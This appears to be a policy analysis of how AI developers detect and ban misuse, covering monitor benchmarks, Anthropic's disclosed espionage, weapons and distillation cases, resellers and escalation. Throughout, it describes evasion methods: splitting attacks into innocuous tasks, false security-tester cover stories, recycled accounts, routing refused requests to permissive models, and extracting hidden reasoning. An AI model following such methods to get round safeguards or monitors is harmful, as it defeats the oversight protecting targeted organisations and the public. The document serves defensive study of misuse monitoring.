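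Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, making more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user identities. They could see its suspicion scores and clusters, which a real attacker could not. They found that superficial changes could scatter one attack across neighbouring clusters and delay a review. Ambiguous requests also stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to check several related clusters at once and keep only the strongest evidence.

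Unexpectedly, the monitor in the exercise also became better at catching jailbreaks as similar attempts accumulated across sessions, because people working on a jailbreak tend to reuse versions of it, even after switching accounts. An attacker who needs hundreds of tries to get past a safeguard therefore gives the monitor many similar attempts to detect. Brown and colleagues nevertheless conclude that someone who works hard to disguise each part of a task can still get some of it done.

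### Raising the alarm at the right moment

An alarm is of little use if it comes after the data is gone. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested the timing of alarms on about 6,200 artificial records of AI agents at work. In the harmful records, they marked a window that opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal.

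In one record, the agent decides at message 25 to send an email that tricks people into giving up their passwords. At message 68, it sends the stolen data to the attacker. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt a user who had not yet done anything wrong, and an alarm at message 71 would come too late.

Pramod and colleagues let each monitor flag up to 10% of harmless records. Under that limit, most monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of the harmful records with divided tasks. But their first alarm fell inside the window for good timing in only 14% to 50% of cases, and nearly all the rest came too early, often during preparation. When the researchers also accepted alarms up to four messages early, the share of well-timed alarms rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they rechecked.

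An early alarm is better for a developer than a late one, because the developer can watch the account more closely without blocking anything. The developer could also check the user's identity, though a ban at that stage would be based on weak evidence.

The monitors also flagged many refusals. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful records and changed the copies so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. On most models, even the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The benchmark counts those flags as mistakes because no harm followed. A team investigating the user might disagree, since a refused request is still evidence of what the person wanted.

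Judging an agent's actions works better than judging intent for detecting prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that someone else's agent will read. A monitor that judged the intent of the tasks in the conversation had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. A version that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.985, and it was almost as good as the first monitor on divided tasks.

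The benchmark probably makes monitoring look easier than it is. A single language model wrote all the agents' actions and simulated the results, and other models marked where the harm began. Two models that marked the same 40 records chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of them. Pramod and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds using the test records, and a fairer method cut the share of well-timed alarms by about 12 percentage points for one model. Unlike real attackers, the simulated ones did not adapt to the monitor.

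### What Anthropic caught, and when

The best-documented case is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed on 13 November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for people it finds misusing AI). Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims.

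By then, the group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. The group's software split each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and assigned them to copies of Claude. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

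Anthropic says that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually led to its detection, but that the deception had worked long enough for the group to launch the campaign. At its busiest, the group made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first reported thousands per second, but corrected this the next day.) That volume helped distinguish the operation from ordinary use, so a smaller operation might not have stood out. The volume also built up only after the attacks had begun.

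The attackers also worked much faster than the investigators. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness in a target's systems and break in, and people spent at most ten minutes reviewing its work. Stealing and sorting a database's contents took two to six hours. At six hours each, an uninterrupted group could carry out 40 thefts in a row over ten days. Anthropic limited this by banning accounts throughout the investigation.

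The ban could not undo all of the harm. The group had already stolen passwords and private data, and evidence suggested that it had passed its access to some networks on to other teams, who could use it without Claude. Most of the 30 targets escaped, but some of those attacks might have failed without the ban, partly because Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot work out how long it went unnoticed.

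Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests from the Yemeni weapons group it calls GTG-87001, but not all of them, and they did not stop the group's project. The group was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic design. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. The members hid what the software was for and spread their work over many sessions, so no single session revealed the whole plan.

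Each refusal denied the group one piece of help but did not by itself uncover its weapons programme. The group could continue with the help it did get until investigators connected the sessions, which they had not done before the rocket test. Within hours of the test's apparent failure, the group returned to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic does not report how many requests it blocked or how long the group had been using Claude before the ban, so the case cannot provide a detection rate.

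When an account receives many refusals on related subjects, investigators also have a reason to read its other sessions, including those that were not flagged. The Yemeni case suggests that this review matters at least as much as making the classifier stricter.

The third case contained almost nothing that a classifier could block. A user whom Anthropic calls GTG-27006 claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau and had Claude help buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for the Russian government and defence industry. The user wanted magnetic sensors from Germany, several thousand wafers for solar panels in space, and oxygen systems for aircrew. Claude found intermediaries in China and Hong Kong, drafted requests for quotes that concealed the final customer, and compared prices for about 40 items per tender.

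Anthropic comments that such requests "seem individually mundane", and import businesses send similar ones every day. But the account also contained briefings to the user's director that openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. An investigator could have understood the whole scheme from those briefings, though a monitor that checked only the emails would have found nothing unusual. Account-level monitoring may succeed in cases like this because people explain their plans to colleagues even when they are careful with outsiders.

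Anthropic banned the account and set up extra monitoring for attempts to open new ones. The ban may have come too late for some of the purchases, because the user had asked Claude to change the recipient on an order that had supposedly already shipped.

A fourth operation, unusual in having a known start date, began in mid-May 2026, when a Russian freelance team started using Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones. The published cases run only to August 2026, so Anthropic must have stopped this one within about three and a half months. By then, the team had loaded code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, but eight had only ever been used for ordinary freelance work, so there was little in their history to raise suspicion.

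These cases show that developers can catch serious misuse before it achieves its final purpose, but usually only after it has partly succeeded. Anthropic had more time to catch weapons projects than hacking, because a rocket or drone takes months to build and test. In some of the ShinyHunters break-ins, the hackers stole large amounts of data within hours of first gaining access. A week-long investigation may be fast enough to stop a weapons project but too slow to prevent thefts like these.

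### The cases nobody finds

All four operations are known because Anthropic found them. A developer that catches 50 operations in a year can't tell from that count whether it caught 90% of them or 5%.

Finding no misuse is just as ambiguous. Apart from one distillation campaign, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This could be because the safeguards are strong, because fewer people have access to some of these models, or because the people misusing them were better at hiding.

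A developer could estimate the number of missed cases by borrowing a method that biologists use to count wild animals. It would compare two independent ways of finding misuse, such as its own classifiers and tips from other companies. If the first finds n₁ groups, the second finds n₂, and m groups appear on both lists, the total is roughly

n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the classifiers find 40 groups, tips lead to 30, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 100. The developer has found 58 different groups, so it has probably missed about 42.

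The estimate is too low if both methods tend to catch the same careless people. If the overlap were 24 instead of 12, the formula would give a total of 50, and the developer would seem to have missed four. Skilled groups that avoid both methods would not affect the calculation.

Developers can also test their monitoring by having a red team run imitation misuse campaigns in live traffic without warning the investigators. If the investigators find 40 of 50 campaigns, they catch about 80% of campaigns like those. The test can also measure how far each campaign got before anyone noticed, which is rarely clear from the published cases. But the red team can imitate only the methods it knows about, and it learns many of those from operations that somebody has already caught.

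## Do blocked users stop, return or go elsewhere?

After a developer bans them, some operations stop seeking help with the same activity from any AI model. Some return to the same developer through new accounts or an intermediary (re-entry). Others move the work to a different model, provider or method (displacement). An operation can also change its requests or accounts so that the developer no longer recognises it (adaptation). Adaptation often accompanies re-entry, and a large operation may do several of these things at once.

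### Telling the outcomes apart

A developer that sees no further activity after a ban can't tell whether the group gave up, moved to a competitor or returned in a better disguise. Suppose it bans 100 groups, of which 30 give up, 30 move elsewhere and 40 return. If it recognises only half of the returning groups, it will count 20 returns and might conclude that its bans stopped 80 groups, when only 30 gave up.

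In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called A2Z. Anthropic later exposed an operation on Claude linked to the same actor, and OpenAI connected the two only because Anthropic had published its findings. Without those findings, the group behind A2Z could have appeared to have stopped.

Each outcome leaves different evidence, and much of it lies outside the developer's own records:

| Outcome | Evidence that would identify it |
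|---|---|
| Giving up | No related requests at any provider, and the scams, posts or attacks themselves stop |
| Re-entry | New accounts that share payment details, proxies, code or documents with the banned ones |
| Displacement | Matching requests in another provider's records, or an operation that continues without the first provider's model |
| Adaptation | The same project under new wording, new cover stories or a new pattern of accounts |

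To measure how often each outcome occurs, developers would have to follow a whole set of banned groups for months and pool their records. CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, short codes computed from a text, so that companies can spot the same request on two services without sharing its text. CNAS intends the database to catch distillation campaigns, but companies could also use it to see where banned users go. A group that reworded all its requests might still escape notice.

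Developers could also run an experiment on low-risk cases, such as small spam networks. They could randomly choose which networks to ban immediately and which to only restrict for a month, then compare how much spam each group sent.

Even a suspected return can be impossible to prove. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an account on X that posted ChatGPT-made cartoons criticising American tariffs. The account had also shared images of the Philippine president that appeared in "Nine—emdash Line", a Chinese operation OpenAI had banned the year before. The investigators decided that this was too little evidence to connect the account to the operation. The same people might have returned, or two teams might have taken pictures from the same collection.

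### What followed bans and refusals at Anthropic

The reseller platform that served virologists both returned to Claude after a ban and sent requests to other models. Before Anthropic banned it in May 2026, the platform already had a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic says the operator returned within days and then set up a pre-release test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the rerouting code, which the operator had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

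The platform's users could still reach Claude through companies with zero data retention, and Claude helped edit documents from the chikungunya project. The documents described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function rather than a gain. That wording may have made the work look safer, although Anthropic does not claim the researchers chose it for that reason.

The operator lost some accounts and a few days to the ban. The refusals had a more lasting effect, because they gave the operator a reason to keep the most sensitive requests away from Claude. But the virologists may have got the same help from another company's model. Anthropic had shared its findings with the other affected AI laboratories, but does not report whether they blocked the platform.

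The bird flu researcher also stayed active, but only on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5, which could not do expert-level biology. Anthropic does not report how often the researcher tried stronger models, or whether they also used other companies' products.

Alibaba's operators returned on a far larger scale. Uren reports that a June 2026 letter from Anthropic to US lawmakers described 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic reported more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The periods overlap, so the two figures cannot be added.

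The campaign appears to have been busier after the first count. The count in the letter works out at about 640,000 exchanges a day. If it was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place after 5 June, or roughly 2.2 million a day. Traffic may have more than tripled, or Anthropic may have found earlier traffic that it had missed in June. Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. It does not say when it banned the first pool of accounts, so outsiders cannot compare traffic before and after the ban.

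Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, instead responded to a safeguard by switching models. In June it had copied Claude's reasoning by rotating through 273 fraudulent accounts in ten days. Before releasing GLM 5.3, its researchers turned public lists of software flaws into hacking puzzles and tried to collect Fable's solutions. After giving up on Fable, they collected solutions from another American laboratory's best model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

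This is the clearest published case of a safeguard persuading someone to stop attacking a particular model, and they still went elsewhere. The case may not be typical. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Fable while evading detection. His claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's September report, which counts a single distillation case involving Fable and says Moonshot's campaign targeted the Opus models.

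Users returned after being banned in the virology and Alibaba cases, while strong safeguards kept Zhipu and the influenza researcher on other models. Four cases that Anthropic chose to publish cannot establish a rule, but a plausible reason for the difference is that users can regain full access after a ban by opening a new account, which does not weaken a classifier.

Both Zhipu and the influenza researcher ended up partly using older Claude models. A developer therefore controls some of the models its blocked users can switch to. If it protects its newest model well but a slightly older one only lightly, attackers can use the older one and lose only the difference in capability.

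### Adapting to each new defence

Copiers also changed their methods when Anthropic changed its defences. To protect Claude's reasoning, Anthropic replaced the full text with a coded reference that only served to let its own system look up the reasoning later. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Editing the earlier parts of a conversation is another common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning, so Anthropic added a control with Fable 5.1 that stops new business accounts from doing this.

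When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to CNAS. This switch wasn't a response to a ban, but a group that can do this already has people watching the developer and software that can change targets quickly. It is therefore likely to recover quickly from a block too.

One operation returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI banned its accounts. "Stop News", apparently the work of a Russian marketing company, used ChatGPT to write articles and make images for fake news sites in Africa and Britain. OpenAI exposed it in October 2024 and banned another set of its accounts in 2025. By then the operation was making far fewer images. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, also saw the operation's use of AI images fall drastically after OpenAI and Meta published reports on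 it. The operators had turned to short videos and were using ChatGPT to write scripts and scene descriptions, apparently for another company's video generator.

The new version reached few people. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, although one of its videos drew 63,300 views. OpenAI also lowered its rating of the original operation's reach, but this is not evidence that the ban worked. It did so only because researchers had discovered that the operation's supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fictional.

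### Using several models at once

Many groups use several models from the start, which makes it easier to switch when one provider blocks them. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which most of the "people" were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 personas. Another company's model suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired, and a third edited the pictures. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other laboratories. If it had acted alone, the studio would have needed to replace only one part of its system.

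In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to plan a Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, but the campaign went ahead. OpenAI found that the wider programme had hundreds of staff and ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers.

The campaign still had little impact. By late November, no video on one of its YouTube channels had more than four views, and the user admitted in their own report that social media companies had removed almost 200 accounts in the first few days. Access to ChatGPT might not have changed this. In a separate Russian operation, six tweets from one batch of ChatGPT text received from 57 to more than 150,000 views, and the most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers. Removing the accounts that spread propaganda may therefore matter more than blocking access to the model that writes it.

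Networks that lose their AI accounts can also keep operating on social media. After OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind Nine—emdash Line, the Philippine news site Philstar found part of the network still posting on X. The network kept its audience, though it was tiny.

### The market for resold access

Most of Anthropic's returning users came back through proxy resellers, known in China as "transfer stations", which forward requests through accounts that appear to be in permitted countries. CNAS describes an industry with off-the-shelf software for managing thousands of accounts, rented servers concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore, and shops on ordinary Chinese retail sites. The largest seller of Claude access there has completed more than 50,000 transactions.

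Resold access is often much cheaper than the official service. Uren, drawing on research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports discounts of 70% to 90%. Resellers collect the free credit that comes with new accounts, split one subscription among several customers, and sell records of their customers' conversations to companies that train models. Some cheat customers by charging for a leading model and supplying a cheaper one. Others use stolen access keys, so someone else pays the bill.

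Resellers also budget for bans, and one, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its expenses. The June letter's figures imply about 1,150 exchanges per Alibaba account. If a replacement account cost $5, an invented price, replacing all 25,000 accounts would cost $125,000, or less than half a cent per exchange.

Identity checks raise that price but don't make it prohibitive. Resellers produce fake documents, and when those fail, their agents travel to poorer countries and recruit real people to pass the checks in person. If each recruit cost $50, 25,000 accounts would cost $1.25 million. Alibaba could afford that, and a student needs only a share of one account.

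Uren argues that this market will outlast any enforcement short of a total ban. Professors, programmers and hobbyists buy from it, so it would survive even if every laboratory stopped copying. Customers in China also have no legal way to buy the American services, so resellers could raise prices a good deal without losing them to an official seller. He thinks the US government's brief export controls on Fable and Mythos probably would have stopped the copying, but only because they stopped nearly everyone from using the models.

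He argues convincingly that the market will survive, but says less about its size or what passes through it. Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, accepts that determined laboratories will find intermediaries in other countries, but supports penalties because they would push copying into slower, more expensive and smaller channels. For example, a reseller that survives by serving students may be unable to supply 3 million exchanges a day.

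Developers can also restrict who can use a model. Anthropic does not offer Mythos 5 to the public and saw no attempts to distil it. Outsiders can still get in, and Fedasiuk notes that hobbyists on the chat service Discord gained access to Anthropic's most restricted model before its public release. But that kind of access is difficult to turn into a product, because a reseller can't promise that it will be as reliable as access to a public model.

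The trade in conversation transcripts is harder to disrupt. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts that intermediaries had logged while their customers used Claude. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect transcripts itself. A laboratory that buys transcripts needs no account, so Anthropic can only ban the intermediary. Some of the "Claude" answers in these transcripts could come from weaker models that resellers passed off as Claude, which may limit the damage.

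### Open-weight models as a substitute

A blocked user can avoid resellers by running an open-weight model. How much this weakens a ban depends on the quality of the best open models. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models have historically lagged by six months to a year, which is a reasonable guide to the overall gap.

The gap between Chinese and American models varies widely by task. CNAS finds that Chinese models are closer to American ones on tests of science and programming than on abstract puzzles. The gap makes a practical difference when someone is looking for unknown software flaws or planning difficult experiments, but not when they are writing a phishing email.

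Attackers' behaviour also suggests that open models are not yet full substitutes. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot build some of the best open-weight models, yet all three sent Claude thousands of requests a day under false identities to obtain its answers. The virologists' platform kept sending ordinary work to Claude after it had found other models for the sensitive requests. Both operations in OpenAI's June 2026 report used ChatGPT, although Chinese models were available and the Chinese state's influence teams favour them. OpenAI could not tell why. The operators may have wanted better English or just liked the product.

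The gap also limits how long a successful ban can be useful. Suppose open models will match a capability in nine months, and the developer takes three months to find and permanently exclude a group that misuses it. The ban then denies the group that capability for six months at most. A ban after nine months would have almost no effect on the group's access to it.

### How much does distillation matter?

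If copying helps open models catch up, failing to stop it also makes every other ban less effective. CNAS believes it helps a great deal. It cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February 2026 contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The worked examples used to train DeepSeek's R1 model contained about 6.4 billion tokens. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had shared the exchanges equally, each would have had 8 to 21 times as many.

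Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, notes that MiniMax made 13 million exchanges and Moonshot 3.4 million, while DeepSeek made only 150,000. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the total, or less than 4 billion tokens on the same estimate, yet its models were among China's strongest. Sokhansanj suggests that copying on DeepSeek's scale may have been close to ordinary industry practice, and that researchers should find out how much such copying contributes before governments impose severe restrictions.

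Fedasiuk also thinks Washington exaggerates the effect. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and credits Moonshot with its own work on groups of cooperating AI agents. He thinks stopping the attacks would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

Newer evidence has weakened part of Sokhansanj's argument. He wrote in July, before Anthropic attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days of that month, about 80 times the earlier total. He also saw no evidence that copiers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but Anthropic has since described both DeepSeek and Moonshot doing this. His main question remains open, because a count of exchanges does not measure how much a model improved.

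Anthropic reports that in its experiments, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also reports that dangerous biological and hacking abilities could improve even when the copied answers contained little on those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures and has an interest in the result. CNAS adds that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if copying were not worthwhile. This is a fair argument that copying has some value, but it doesn't show that the value is large, because even a modest improvement would be worth buying at a fraction of the official price.

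Once a laboratory has trained a model on Claude's answers and published it, a later ban cannot undo the gain. Other developers can then learn from the published model without using Claude. Disruption therefore has to stop the copying before the answers are used in training.

### What happened to DDoS-for-hire services

The best measurements of repeated disruption come from another illegal online market, DDoS-for-hire services. For a few tens of dollars a month, anyone can use them to launch DDoS attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Police have shut down many of these services, and researchers can count the attacks before and after because sensors on the internet record them.

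*Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) analysed five years of attacks. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect, and closing a single booter service reduced attacks only briefly. Broader action had longer-lasting effects. When HackForums closed the section of its site where the services advertised, attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks. An FBI operation in December 2018, which combined takedowns with arrests, cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

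*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) studied a larger international campaign that began in December 2022. More than half of the services that police seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day. All of those seized in the second wave returned, typically within two days. The returning sites lost 80% to 90% of their visitors because many customers did not follow them to their new addresses. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but for about six weeks at most, and the second wave made little difference. Discussions among users and sellers did suggest that pressure was building, as people felt less safe and some operators left the business.

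A 30% cut in attacks that lasts six weeks prevents about 3.5% of a year's attacks. Repeating the operation every six weeks would prevent 30% if each wave worked as well as the first, but the weak second wave gives reason to doubt this. The studies support broad, frequent disruption, and show that a business can return almost immediately and still be much smaller than before.

That last finding may not apply to AI resellers. A DDoS seller who loses a web address loses customers because they no longer know where to find the service. When Anthropic bans a reseller's accounts, the reseller replaces them, and its customers may not notice. Taking down the reseller's shop or relay network is closer to taking away a DDoS seller's web address. Anthropic and its partners did this in the virology case, but the operator recovered within days.

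Unlike the police, who act once every few years, AI developers can act every day. They also see the requests themselves, which a reseller can't hide from them. But they can't arrest anyone, and they lack an independent measure like the DDoS sensors, because most AI misuse leaves no trace that outsiders can count. Repeating these studies for AI would therefore require the developers' records.

### What a delay is worth

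If groups keep returning, the benefit of a ban depends on how quickly the developer finds them again. Let T be the average time before the developer detects a returning group, and d the time the group needs to regain access. The share of time during which the group can use the model is

T / (T + d)

A blocked group that returns in three days and then works undetected for 60 has access about 95% of the time. If the developer finds it in three days instead of 60, that falls to 50%. Making re-entry harder could have the same effect, but the group would have to stay away for 60 days instead of three. Faster detection is probably easier, because resellers replace accounts so cheaply.

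Interruptions hurt some operations more than others. An influence campaign timed for an election may fail if it loses the final week, and a hacker exploiting a newly announced software flaw has to act before the victims fix it. But a laboratory collecting training data can resume where it stopped. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, so it would have lost about 16 million of its 151 million exchanges in a ten-day interruption, and only if the second pool of accounts had not been ready.

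Losing access to Claude for a few days makes little difference to a biological research project that lasts years. Keeping the researchers on weaker models for the whole project could matter much more, provided that no other company offers them a stronger one.

A ban also stops the developer from seeing what a group is doing, unless the group returns. When the virologists' operator came back, Anthropic learned that the chikungunya research had gone beyond a funding proposal and saw how the platform sent refused requests to other companies' models. Anthropic could use that knowledge to recognise the next set of accounts or to warn those companies.

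## Does continuous disruption provoke escalation?

Banning a group may lead to three kinds of escalation, an increase in the intensity or reach of a conflict, with different causes and victims. In technical escalation, each side improves its tools and disguises. In behavioural escalation, the group turns to more harmful acts, such as stealing access instead of buying it. If a government backs the group, the ban may also lead to political escalation, in which states retaliate against each other, for example with sanctions or export bans. A developer can track technical escalation in its own records, but the other two kinds mostly hurt other people, so it may overlook them when deciding how aggressively to disrupt misuse.

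### Healey and Snyder's critique

US Cyber Command's stated goal is a more secure and stable cyberspace, and the theorists of persistent engagement expected repeated contact to teach opponents the limits of "agreed competition". Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, doubt that it will. Jason Healey has twice worked on cyber policy in the White House, and Jack Snyder is a political scientist at Columbia University (not the Glenn Snyder who wrote about denial). They accept that disruption may stop particular operations, but they doubt that it will calm the competition overall.

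Negative feedback keeps a system stable by counteracting changes, as when a thermostat turns the heating off because a room is too hot. With positive feedback, each change causes a further change in the same direction, as when two states answer each other's attacks with larger ones. Suppose each state means to reply in kind but sees the other's last attack as 20% worse than the attacker does. After ten replies, the attacks are about six times as severe as the first one. If each state instead saw the other's attacks as 20% milder, the tenth reply would be only about a tenth as severe as the first attack.

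Healey and Snyder look for something that could keep escalation in check. Empires stop expanding when holding more distant territory costs more than it brings in, and a military rivalry can stabilise when a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attack. They find nothing similar in cyberspace, where all the main rivals consider offence vital and have become used to easy gains at little risk.

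The rivals also disagree about the rules. In a 1980 experiment, the political scientist Robert Axelrod found that the best strategy in a repeated game was tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the other player cheats and then responding in kind. Tit-for-tat works only if both players agree on what counts as cheating. US intelligence agencies concluded that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he blamed Washington for the Olympic doping scandal and for the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth. He apparently thought he was retaliating, but Americans were outraged and the conflict intensified.

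One government can also send contradictory signals. The US military might tolerate a Chinese spying operation because it considers such spying normal, while the Justice Department indicts the spies and the Treasury imposes sanctions.

The risk of escalation depends heavily on what the rivals want. In a balanced competition, each side seeks limited gains and doesn't expect to win outright. Each holds back because it would lose more than it gained by escalating, so they may not need to agree on rules. In a competition for dominance, each side holds back for now but hopes eventually to control the contest and set its rules. A side that gave in would then lose a great deal, which tempts each to take bigger risks in the hope that the other will yield first. Agreed rules would be more valuable here but harder to reach. Healey and Snyder think persistent engagement suits a balanced competition,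 but American leaders increasingly talk about dominance.

Healey and Snyder also argue that persistent engagement has a poor record. If it worked, hostile states should by now be attacking less often or doing less damage. After eight years, they see no obvious fall in attacks, and the consequences keep getting worse. Cyber Command's statements to Congress list dozens of activities but no opponent that backed down. Under the theory, the right response to continued attacks is to disrupt harder, so any failure can become a reason to do more of the same. Since 2018, Healey has asked for a timetable and for criteria that would show the policy was not working.

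One of the steepest falls in hostile activity followed political pressure rather than disruption. In 2013 President Obama's national security adviser, Tom Donilon, said publicly that Chinese cyber theft had become a concern at every level of government and put the whole US-China relationship at risk. Senior American officials and the security company FireEye said China later cut these operations drastically. Miller and Pollard, however, say China kept stealing intellectual property for years after Xi had agreed to stop. Both accounts could be right if the thefts fell sharply without ending, or fell and then rose again.

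American disruption may have reduced hostile operations even though they have not fallen since 2018. Suppose they rose from 100 a year to 150, but would have reached 200 without the policy. It would have prevented a quarter of the 200 even though the number rose. But the policy's supporters can't assume that things would have been worse without it, so Healey's demand for criteria is fair. The same demand applies to an AI developer that reports more bans every year.

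### Evidence of restraint

Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett defend persistent engagement partly by arguing that the escalation its critics feared has not occurred. States hack each other constantly and have not gone to war over it. Healey and Snyder's complaint that the contest has not become stable can also be true, because a rivalry can stay below the level of war for decades while the thefts and sabotage within it get worse.

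In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan offered an explanation for the restraint, based on how hacking works rather than on an experiment. They argued that a state that wants to retaliate through cyberspace may not have access to a suitable network when it needs it. Even with access, it can't be sure of the effect, which is often small. Using a hacking tool may also reveal it to the victim and make it useless later. Because most cyber operations do limited damage, governments also rarely have a reason to answer one with military force.

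In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed Americans about hypothetical attacks on the United States, varying the weapon but keeping the damage the same. Respondents were more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with the same effects. But ordinary citizens don't order retaliation, and a survey can't reproduce the pressure of a real crisis.

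In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Healey and the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the effect depends on the circumstances. In calm periods, hacking can relieve tension because it lets states hurt each other without sending troops. In a crisis, the same capabilities may push both sides towards war. Healey and Snyder compare the calm-period effect to colonial competition, which some observers credit with easing tension between the European powers in the three decades before 1914. They suspect that today's restraint partly reflects a long period without war between great powers and may not last.

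AI could weaken one of the restraints on escalation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that states have rarely achieved broad, lasting effects through hacking, mainly because they had too few experts for sophisticated, large-scale attacks. He expects AI agents to relieve that shortage. If he is right, evidence from before 2020 may be a poor guide to the next decade, and developers could make escalation less likely by keeping capable agents away from state hackers.

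### What changes when the defender is a company

An AI developer that bans an account only changes who may use its own computers. The banned user loses a service, but the ban doesn't damage their equipment or data. Because bans respond to misuse, they stop if fraudsters stop sending requests, and neither side has to make its next move more severe. Users do have a reason to improve their disguises, so any escalation is most likely to be technical.

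Behavioural escalation is possible too. Someone who can't open an account may steal a company's access key, which turns a breach of the terms of service into a crime with a new victim. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen key for three weeks, but Anthropic does not report that earlier bans drove them to it. Bans probably had little to do with the theft, because the affiliates were already stealing passwords and keys on a huge scale. One of them had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for secrets that programmers had left in the code.

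The disagreement over rules is much clearer in AI. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using ChatGPT's answers to develop competing models. Yet in April 2025, Alibaba researchers published research describing how they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models, which OpenAI might treat as a breach, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times. The Chinese Commerce Ministry objects to the terms themselves. In Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, a ministry spokesperson accuses some American AI companies of abusing their market power through overly broad geographic restrictions. A ban that a developer considers routine can therefore look to China like part of a campaign against it.

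One report suggests that limits may be forming. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of training data. This resembles the learning that the theory of agreed competition predicts. But the developers were reportedly worried about the political sensitivity of distillation, so diplomatic pressure may have prompted the question more than account bans did.

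### Malware that rebuilds itself

Anthropic's clearest case of technical escalation is the Russian espionage group it calls GTG-20006. Its activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group linked to the Russian state. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system from one company, then spent several days working out how the product was built.

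Spies have traditionally used a set of hacking tools until security companies learned to recognise it, then built another, so good detection made a lot of work for them. The group GTG-20006 automated the rebuilding. Its AI agents monitored whether security products had detected any of its malware, and when one had, they kept rewriting the malware until no product detected it. The group then placed the new version on disposable servers, ready for use against victims. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

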